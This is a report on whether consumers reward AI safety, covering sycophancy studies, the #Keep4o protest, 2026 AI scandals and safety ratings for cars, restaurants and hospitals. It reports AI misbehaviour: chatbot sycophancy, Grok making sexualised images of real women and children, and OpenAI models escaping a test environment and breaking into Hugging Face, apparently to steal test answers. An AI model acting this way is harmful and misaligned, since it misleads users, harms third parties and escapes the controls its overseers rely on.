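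Users can also notice sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter them and support whatever they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warned that if people prefer and trust sycophantic models, companies may have an incentive to build them. Buyers would then be encouraging companies to make a less safe product.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found little sign that users want more flattery than they already get. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before most decisions, they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Of the considerations the standard chatbot raised, 62% supported what the user was already leaning towards. The researchers instructed a second version to help users feel confident in their leaning, which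 raised the share to 77%.

Participants then rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that the researchers would act on a few of these choices. They rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that could be due to chance. The underlying model made a bigger difference, though participants didn't know which one they had used. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

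Other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one that had an "objective" persona. The ordinary one scored higher for both satisfaction (4.41 vs. 3.76) and trust (4.26 vs. 3.73).

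Differences in what the experiments compared help reconcile their results. Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was already sycophantic, as were all 54 other models they tested, and they suggest that companies may already offer about as much validation as users like. The other two studies offered people a less flattering option, and most people didn't want it. The kind of conversation may matter too, since many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake in making a good decision. On this evidence, users wouldn't reward a company for making its chatbot more sycophantic, but they might well punish it for making the chatbot more candid.

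### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August.

About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and some users mourned it as a dead friend. Roughly 13% described depending on it, often for work. One user said that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to demand rights or fair treatment (27.7% compared with 14.9%).

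The protest shows that users can care enough about a model to fight for it, and that a company may give in quickly. Lai found relatively few posts about moving to a competitor. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining). These users relied on voice, partly because they believed that no other company could supply the same companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote about a chatbot they had named. A poor safety grade would have to overcome that kind of attachment to get such users to switch.

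The protests don't show that people preferred an unsafe model. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, so the protesters weren't choosing between GPT-4o and a safer alternative. Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and removing any popular model might have provoked it. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their feelings.

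Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, liked GPT-4o less than its successor GPT-5.2. But they chatted for only three minutes, which is too short to form the kind of attachment that drove the protest. The protesters were unusually attached to the model, and most users probably fall somewhere in between. A company that replaced a well-loved model for safety reasons could still face a similar protest, and keeping the old model available, as OpenAI did, would leave its risks in place.

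### Why answers and choices differ

One common explanation for the gap between what people say they want and what they buy is that answering a hypothetical question doesn't require them to spend any money. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked 1,099 Germans to rate designs for an AI that detects tax fraud. Respondents generally gave about equal weight to all seven ethical principles, including privacy, fairness and security. The designs had no prices, so respondents didn't have to decide which principles they would pay for. Zou's figure of $11.20 a month is also hypothetical, and she treats her figures as relative values, which may differ from what people would pay in a real market.

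But people don't always lose interest when the money is real. Erlei and colleagues' participants paid for protection, and many paid too much. In earlier field experiments that Erlei and colleagues cite, many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for better privacy. The results may differ because the lab participants could see more clearly what they were buying. The label in the lab promised complete protection against an immediate loss of a known size, which hardly any purchase in a shop can offer.

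Attention may explain more. Erlei and colleagues explained the risk to all their participants and admitted only those who answered four comprehension questions correctly, so all of them were attentive buyers. Most people in Zou's survey knew much less about the products they used. Those who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations used on average 0.34 more of the five privacy protections than similar people who didn't know. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more protections.

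Zou concludes that people lack information, not concern, but her figures support a weaker claim. Two extra points of concern are associated with as many additional protections as knowing the policy is. People who want to protect themselves may also look up the policy for that reason. If so, telling everyone else about it would have less effect than the comparison suggests. All the factors in her analysis together account for 18% of the variation in how many protections people use.

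Another possible explanation is that most people use these products for free. In Zou's survey, 68% of ChatGPT's users and 82% of Gemini's had no paid plan. These users can't show that they value safety by paying more for it, and a company loses no subscription revenue when they leave. But they could still switch to a safer free product, and four in five users had already tried a second assistant. Free access therefore helps explain why safety has little effect on what people pay, but not why they stay with the same product.

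The last explanation is that, as with the engineered epidemic, one cancelled subscription hardly changes a shared risk. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A rule that binds every company might reduce both risks. Someone could therefore consistently accept a $5 rise in her monthly bill in exchange for such a rule, but refuse to pay $5 to switch companies on her own.

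This would explain why large majorities want safety standards but few users name safety as a reason for choosing their chatbot. The privacy experiments can't test this explanation, because in both of them the person who pays for protection also benefits from it. To test it properly, researchers would have to offer people a product labeled as protecting only strangers and measure how much they pay for it.

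## Did AI scandals in 2026 cost the companies customers?

In 2026, three scandals gave people a reason to leave an AI company out of concern for other people. In January, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic had lost its own contract for insisting on limits to military use. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Grok gained users during its scandal. ChatGPT lost some, though far fewer than the headlines suggested. The consumer figures show no clear effect from the attack on Hugging Face.

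Most of these figures come from firms that estimate how many people download and open mobile apps. They leave out businesses that pay for access to a model and people who use a chatbot only through its website. Market share here means an app's share of daily active users, the people who open any of a chosen group of apps on a given day. An app can lose share while gaining users, and its share can change when the analysts add another app to the group.

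### Grok's pictures

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began tagging Grok and asking it to undress people digitally. Grok did so for pictures of women and children. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* cites the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

The Grok app became more popular as the outrage grew. It rose from 44th place in Apple's app store on the day after Christmas to fourth by the time Molla wrote. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, put its daily downloads at around 500,000 in late December and close to a million in early January.

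Grok's US market share rose too. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), using data from the analytics firm Apptopia, put it at 17.8% in January, up from 14% in December. Reuters' January shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so they seem to cover only those three apps. Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), covers more apps and shows Grok rising from 12% to 15.2%. Both show a gain of more than three percentage points in a month, and although some users may have left in disgust, more people joined.

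The scandal may not have caused all of this growth. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters he suspected the biggest reason was promotion on X, which puts Grok on its navigation bar and includes it in some paid subscriptions. Grok's share was already rising by about 1.3 points a month before the scandal, from 8% in September to 12% in December. Promotion could explain that trend, but it doesn't explain why the monthly gain more than doubled in January.

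The image tool is a likely reason. *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini* (Low, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article in which Georgia Wells reports that Grok downloads peaked after an update let users virtually undress people in photos. Former employees told the Journal that settings for sexualised content had increased engagement. Other people may have been curious about an app they kept seeing in the news.

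Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to the analytics firm AppMagic, whose figures Wells used. Apptopia found that Grok's market share fell from 15.3% in February to 13.5% in March, and that its daily users in the United States fell 28.2% from April to June.

There are better explanations for this than delayed punishment by consumers. Downloads count new installations, so they fall when a craze ends even if nobody deletes the app. xAI had also restricted the feature behind the craze, and Social Media Today suggests that limiting some functions to paying users reduced people's interest. If so, Grok lost users because it became somewhat safer, which is the opposite of what supporters of the selection route hope for.

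The end of the craze may not explain the whole fall. April's downloads averaged about 277,000 a day, well below the 500,000 a day Kantrowitz reported for late December. The two estimates come from different firms, and Christmas may have raised the earlier one, but Grok probably had other problems. Apptopia found that the share of Grok's users who also used Claude had risen 171% since January, to 11.1% in May. The users who left were mostly casual ones, since frequent users made up a growing share of those who remained. This pattern fits people who had come to try the image tool, but it also fits people who found a better chatbot.

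The scandal had no visible effect on the share of people who paid for Grok. Wells cites a survey of more than 260,000 American consumers and workers in which 0.174% paid for it in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173% a year earlier.

xAI's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying users, while leaving the separate app and website largely untouched. X later announced curbs that stopped Grok's account there from producing such pictures, but Reuters found in February that the chatbot still made them when asked. That month, an xAI executive boasted to staff that the company had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure that Google had published for its own tool.

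The app was climbing the charts when xAI imposed the first restriction, so lost customers can't explain it. Official pressure fits the timing better. Molla reports that Europe and India had announced investigations, Britain's prime minister had promised action, and three American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The press was attacking the company at the same time, so it's hard to say which pressure mattered most. The senators' request also shows that customers aren't the only possible threat to revenue, since an app that Apple and Google won't carry has trouble finding new users even if many people want it.

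### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

The second scandal began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. It lost the contract on Friday 27 February, and hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the label bars the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

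Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic had wanted. The dispute was about military use and surveillance, not how thoroughly either company tested its models, so users who switched to Claude that weekend were not necessarily rewarding better testing.

Many users also had political reasons to leave. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT had started in late January, a month before the contract. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting Donald Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They also objected that the immigration agency ICE used a ChatGPT-powered tool to screen résumés. Mint's *Mass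 exodus looms for OpenAI* reports that, after the Pentagon deal, the campaign said on its website that a successful boycott would make chief executives "think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

The most widely repeated number from that weekend, from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, was a 295% rise in American uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's American app store.

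The 295% rise in uninstalls started from a low base, because very few people delete an app on a normal day. Suppose that 1,000 out of every million users usually do. A 295% increase would bring that to 3,950, or about 0.4% of users. Lee also found that uninstalls over the first four days averaged three times their usual level. In this example, that would mean 8,000 extra deletions per million users over the four days, or 0.8%. People who delete the app can also keep using ChatGPT in a browser, and paying users still have to cancel their subscriptions separately.

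Other figures from the same firm were less dramatic. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, probably because use usually drops at weekends. Visits to its website on Sunday were down 17% on the previous week, which suggests a bigger loss, but Lee dates the earlier figure to a Monday, when people may use ChatGPT more for work.

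QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that this counted people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of them. The share of revenue lost could have been larger if most of those who left were subscribers. If all 2.5 million had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. That is the upper limit on these figures, and some of those people had only posted about the boycott.

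A small loss for OpenAI could still be a large gain for Anthropic. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that more than a million people signed up each day that week.

### What happened to ChatGPT and Claude afterwards

Apptopia's monthly estimates show whether the surge lasted. The table gives each app's share of daily users in the United States.

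| App | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% | – |

ChatGPT lost about three points in March, the first full month after the contract. But it had lost about as much in February, nearly all of it before the contract, and an average of 2.5 points a month since August. Apptopia reported that it lost less than one point in April. Its downloads rose 8% in March. If the boycott sped up ChatGPT's decline, the effect was too small or too short to stand out from the trend.

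ChatGPT kept growing worldwide even as it lost market share. Sensor Tower estimated in June that it had over 1.1 billion monthly users, although its share had fallen below 50% for the first time (The American Bazaar, 2026). In the United States, however, its daily mobile users fell by 12% between January and May.

Claude's gains lasted much longer than a protest normally would. Its share reached about 17% in May and was still 14.9% in September, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. New downloads peaked at 7.42 million in March and fell to 3.26 million by September, still almost five times January's figure.

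Apptopia doubted from the start that the Pentagon dispute was the main cause of Claude's success. Its March brief called that success "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns" and noted that the app had been improving its position since late January. Apptopia also found that Claude's churn, the rate at which people stop using an app, had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. Market Realist (2026) supports this view, reporting that Claude entered the top 20 in early February and was already sixth on the Wednesday before OpenAI's deal.

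But that brief came out before the March figures, which make the dispute look more important. Claude's daily users rose 167% in March, which Apptopia's own head of research called "a step function, not a trend line". The daily figures also closely match the timing of the news. ChatGPT's American downloads grew 14% on the Friday and fell 13% on the Saturday, after OpenAI announced the contract. An advertising campaign for Claude would not explain such a sudden reversal at ChatGPT.

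Publicity may have mattered as much as approval. In a survey that ended four days before the contract, Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 6% of American adults had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Millions of people first heard of Claude during a week of headlines, and some may have tried it without caring about the Pentagon. Most plausibly, the dispute brought in many of the new users in March, who stayed because they liked the product.

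Most new Claude users don't seem to have abandoned ChatGPT. If Claude had grown mainly through boycotters, the share of its users who also used ChatGPT should have fallen, but it rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". That slightly overstates the case, since Apptopia later found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

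Anthropic made switching to Claude easier at the right time. On 2 March, it announced that Claude's memory feature was free and users could more easily import what another chatbot had stored about them. DesignRush's *Anthropic's Pentagon Contract Fallout* (2026) argues that these changes removed the main practical reason people hesitate to switch.

### Why OpenAI amended the contract

OpenAI kept the contract but agreed within three days to amend it. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said the amended contract would rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI ruled out surveillance using personal data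 bought from companies, and any use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

Of the three scandals, this one offers the best evidence that customers influenced a company. Users were visibly leaving, a competitor was gaining, and the company changed something users had complained about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the bad reviews directly to OpenAI's "damage control". The eventual loss was small, but Altman couldn't have known that on the Monday, when angry reviews were still increasing.

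But journalists and activists attacked the deal too, and Altman may have wanted to limit the damage to the company's reputation regardless of sales. He also urged the government to reverse its decision against Anthropic, which wouldn't have won back any ChatGPT users. Outsiders can't easily check how the military uses AI on classified networks, so customers had to take the new limits largely on trust. The amendment didn't immediately calm them, and uninstalls rose another 8% on the Tuesday.

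### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and data. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from OpenAI's restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. According to sofokleous10.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news report, Hugging Face believed the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face took three days to discover them, and its staff then worked long hours to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

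The models had also got into four other platforms. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*). Marcus, a longstanding critic of the company, accused it of stalling.

For anyone worried about losing control of AI, this was more serious than a badly timed contract. But consumer figures for the following weeks don't show people leaving OpenAI in particular. *GenAI Chatbots*, Apptopia's brief on July (Blacker, 2026), found that every major chatbot app in the United States except Meta AI was flat or losing daily users. It didn't mention the attack. In August the market shrank by another 3.4%, excluding Microsoft's Copilot app, which was closing. That was the third monthly fall in a row, so the decline had started in June, before the attack.

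Claude lost 7% of its daily users in August, a worse result than the market's. If customers had been punishing OpenAI, its competitors should have done better than the market. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) summarises a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that Claude was adding subscribers more slowly in July and August and losing more of them. ChatGPT regained momentum after OpenAI launched several products in July, and it had about three times as many paying consumers in the United States as either Claude or Gemini.

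OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, which also makes a large loss of customers unlikely. Press reports in September described rapid revenue growth at the company but relied on unnamed sources. Revenue is also a poor measure of consumers' reactions because it includes sales to businesses.

Some customers may still have left. A loss of 0.3%, the size of the Pentagon boycott by its organisers' own count, wouldn't be visible in monthly figures that rise and fall by several per cent. App data also leave out software developers who pay OpenAI for direct access to its models. These developers are more likely than the average ChatGPT user to know Hugging Face, and to worry about what an AI agent might do on their network.

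In a September brief on whether Americans were turning against chatbots in general, Apptopia noted that 71% opposed having a data centre in their area, yet chatbot use was higher than a year earlier. Apptopia suggested that many people either weren't angry about AI or disliked it but thought they would fall behind without it. Similarly, some ChatGPT users may have been alarmed by the attack but kept using the product because they needed it for work.

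OpenAI promised a much broader review of what its models had done during training and testing, and that review led to the September disclosures. OpenAI did not visibly lose customers, so the pressure on it more likely came from the companies its models had broken into, the police investigation and the worldwide attention.

### Why customers reacted so differently

The three scandals differed in several ways that could affect whether people switch.

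| | Grok's pictures | Pentagon contract | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Women and children in the pictures | Americans under surveillance, people in war zones | Other companies and their users |
| Easy to picture? | Very | Fairly | Hardly |
| Obvious substitute? | Several, none central to the story | Claude | None clearly free of the problem |
| Did users want what caused the scandal? | Many did | No | No |
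| Consumer reaction | Use rose, then fell after curbs | Brief surge in departures, lasting gain for Claude | No clear reaction |

Grok's audience grew even though its pictures caused the most vivid of the three scandals, and the harm was shocking and easy to understand. The people in the pictures weren't buying anything they could stop buying, and some users wanted exactly what the tool offered. Customers can't be expected to stop a harm when enough of them are paying for the feature that causes it or using it for fun.

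Users who objected to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon could leave ChatGPT without giving up a feature they liked, because the Pentagon work was not why anyone used it. Claude was an obvious alternative, since it was free to try and the story that made OpenAI look bad also made Anthropic look good. Customers worried by the attack on Hugging Face had no such obvious choice. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic itself warned investors in its prospectus of "unknown legal risks" from rogue AI agents.

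Self-interest may also have played a part. American ChatGPT users could imagine the government searching their own conversations, but had little reason to think a break-in at Hugging Face would affect them. However, the Pentagon dispute also involved a boycott campaign already under way and a president whom many ChatGPT users disliked. Three cases are too few to tell how many people would have left without those political motives.

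The companies' responses did not closely match their customer losses. xAI restricted its image tool while its audience was growing, and OpenAI reviewed its models' conduct although consumers had shown no clear reaction to the attack. Only the contract amendment came while customers were visibly leaving. In the other two cases, regulators, the press and the companies that were broken into are more likely than customers to have forced the change.

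## Did safety ratings and recalls change buying and products in other industries?

Common Sense Media wants to do for chatbots what crash tests did for cars. Regulators and nonprofits have rated cars, restaurants and hospitals for decades, long enough for researchers to check what happened to sales and to the products. Products changed more reliably than purchases, though not always for the better. Later scrutiny has weakened the evidence for one of the most celebrated results, a fall in food poisoning after Los Angeles began grading its restaurants.

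### Cars

In the American government's original crash test, a car hits a solid wall head-on at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal standard required when the programme began in the late 1970s. Sensors in the dummies measure the forces of the crash, and engineers use these to estimate the chance of serious injury. When the government introduced star ratings in the 1990s, a car earned five stars in the frontal test if that chance was 10% or less, and one star if it was 46% or more.

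Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments and motoring clubs, published its first results in 1997. In its frontal test, only 40% of the car's width hit a crushable barrier, because many real head-on crashes are off-centre. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, added a harsher "small-overlap" test. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as if the car had clipped a tree. The impact largely misses the structures carmakers had built to absorb a frontal crash.

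Cars with good safety scores tend to have fewer driver deaths. In 1994, Charles Kahane of the American road-safety agency found that in head-on collisions between a car with a good score and one with a poor score, the driver of the better-scoring car was 20 to 25% less likely to die, after he adjusted for the cars' weights.

The best-known case of buyers avoiding a car after a bad safety score is the Rover 100, a small British hatchback whose basic design dated from 1980. It was the only one of the seven small cars in Euro NCAP's first round to get a single star for protecting adults. Sales dropped sharply, and Rover stopped making it around the end of 1997. The rating probably hastened this, but Rover would soon have dropped a 17-year-old design with much newer rivals anyway. The company discontinued the car instead of making it safer because that would have required a new body.

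For most cars, the effect of a rating on sales is hard to isolate, because a car that gets a stronger structure usually gets a new engine, new looks and a new price at the same time. Recalls are easier to study because they come without a redesign. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) summarises two studies of car recalls from the early 1980s. After a recall, sales fell for the recalled model and for cars of a similar size from other makers, but the studies found no drop in sales of the recalled maker's other cars. So buyers react to safety news, but they don't necessarily blame the company responsible.

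The effect on cars is easier to see. Carmakers complained in 1997 that Euro NCAP's criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four stars within months. In the first IIHS small-overlap crash tests, only 2 of 11 midsize luxury cars got the top grade. By 2017, the IIHS counted 97 models that carmakers had structurally changed in response to the test, and nearly three-quarters of them earned the top grade afterwards. Tighter laws and better technology also made cars safer over the same decades, but no law required carmakers to pass the small-overlap test.

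Some carmakers did only as much as the test demanded. In 2015, the IIHS found that Ford had fitted extra structures to the crew-cab version of its F-150 pickup, which the institute would normally test, but not to the extended cab. In 2016, it took seven small SUVs with top grades in the driver-side test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top grade there, and the IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side rating. This kind of loophole is easy to close once somebody looks for it, but people who bought those SUVs in the meantime got cars that were stronger on the left side than on the right.

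Euro NCAP has rated how well cars protect pedestrians, as well as the people inside, since 1997, but for years the pedestrian scores improved much more slowly. The same organisation tested the same cars and published both scores, but a buyer gains nothing from a softer bonnet that protects pedestrians. Comparing the two scores is about as close as the car industry comes to a test of whether buyers reward a company for protecting strangers. The European Union passed a law on pedestrian protection in 2003, and Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of a car's overall rating in 2009.

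### Restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county passed a grading ordinance, and from 16 January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card at its next inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Lower scores were shown as a number. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers could now see the result in the window. Each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the card, and most required it within a year.

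Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax records of quarterly revenue at 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. The figures don't separate higher prices from extra customers, but either would mean diners cared about the grade.

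The average hygiene score also rose, from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but mostly because the county changed its scoring rules twice. Jin and Leslie estimate that the first change added 8.1 points and the second 2.3, while compulsory cards added 4.4, or about 5%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the cards look more than three times as effective as they were.

Reputation alone had not achieved this. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, and that the number of returning customers in an area also affected hygiene. But franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's name, and the cards still brought a significant improvement. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that repeat business protects quality only as far as customers can detect cheating.

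A restaurant's score can rise because its kitchen is cleaner or because the inspector is more lenient. To find out which had happened, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. Food-related admissions in Los Angeles fell 13.3% in 1998, while in the rest of California they rose 3.2%. Jin and Leslie also compared them with admissions for digestive problems unrelated to food, and concluded that the cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20%.

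Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study came out, and that its illness finding was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. In a sceptical 2014 review of disclosure policies, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman complained of a "paucity of data" that such policies work, but they called the Los Angeles study a paradigm of success.

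Ho and colleagues had at first believed the finding. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, they discovered that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that they would struggle to detect even a 20% fall. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and collected decades of reports of laboratory-confirmed infections, which are far more numerous than admissions. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, but 1,701 confirmed cases.

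The longer records revealed a salmonella outbreak in southern California just before the original study began, one of the largest in the state's history. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have been the main source. Egg producers then introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections fell across the region. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and adjacent Orange County, which has not graded its restaurants in modern times.

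| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced the cards, cases fell by about 20% there and by about 41% in Orange County, which had no cards. The original study missed this because it compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the other southern counties as if they had introduced the cards. The model estimated that these imaginary cards cut admissions by about a quarter, about the same as for the real ones.

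Their second objection is to the statistics. A full comparison takes three steps:

1. Take the change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles and subtract the change elsewhere.
2. Do the same for other digestive admissions, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. What remains is the estimated effect of the cards.

Jin and Leslie's model omitted a term, so it assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, food-related admissions there fell by 0.19 and other digestive admissions rose by 0.09 (these are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small, so 0.09 is about 9%). The model instead applied a single fall of 0.05 to both. Los Angeles had nearly the same two trends as the rest of the region, but compared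 with that shared figure, its food-related admissions seemed to have fallen unusually fast and its other digestive admissions to have risen unusually fast. Together, the two errors produced an apparent effect of 0.28. With the missing term restored, the effect was 0.02 in the opposite direction.

The estimated effect depends on the comparison region as well as the missing term. On Ho and colleagues' data, the original model implies that compulsory cards cut admissions by 27%. Adding the term reduces this to 18% when the comparison is the rest of California, and to zero when it is the rest of Southern California. When Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, a very common food infection that the original study had left out, even the comparison with the rest of California no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

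The margin of error around the zero estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the cards may have prevented some illness even though the data can't show it.

In their reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is insignificant, and suggest that the cards may have had spillover effects there. They conceded the point about the missing term, and Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote them as saying that results that include it are "more trustworthy".

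Handan-Nader and Ho make a strong case that spillovers can't explain the figures, even though a chain that retrained its staff in Los Angeles might well have done the same in San Diego. The outbreak explains the timing and geography much better. The decline began in 1994, more than three years before the cards were introduced. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors needed months to visit them all, so any benefit should have appeared there first and reached neighbouring counties later. Instead, admissions dropped by a similar amount across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998. And if cards in one county did protect people in the next, the original study was wrong to use neighbouring counties as a comparison.

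The critics didn't re-examine the revenue figures or the hygiene scores and give no reason to doubt either, so there is still evidence that diners responded to the grades. But without the hospital data, it's no longer clear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more generous inspectors. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inspectors in New York scored so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable.

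A later project in San Francisco studied the effect of showing diners the scores online while they are choosing where to eat. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions there by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. Both buying and rated conduct therefore seem to have changed, although the evidence on conduct again comes from inspectors' records.

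### Hospitals

Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler reported in 2003 that the publicly ranked hospitals in the Wisconsin experiment, described earlier, put their extra effort mainly into areas where they had scored badly. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they found that care at the same hospitals had improved in the clinical area the public report covered. Surveys suggested that the public's opinion of the hospitals had also changed, but their market shares had not.

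Many patients have good reason not to shop around, because they arrive by ambulance or go where their doctor or insurer sends them. But even families choosing a nursing home, who often have more time, hardly used the ratings. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Werner and others in which report cards led people to better homes, though the effect was "minimal".

Ratings can also make hospitals worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. A surgeon can lower that rate by operating better or by turning away the patients who are most likely to die.

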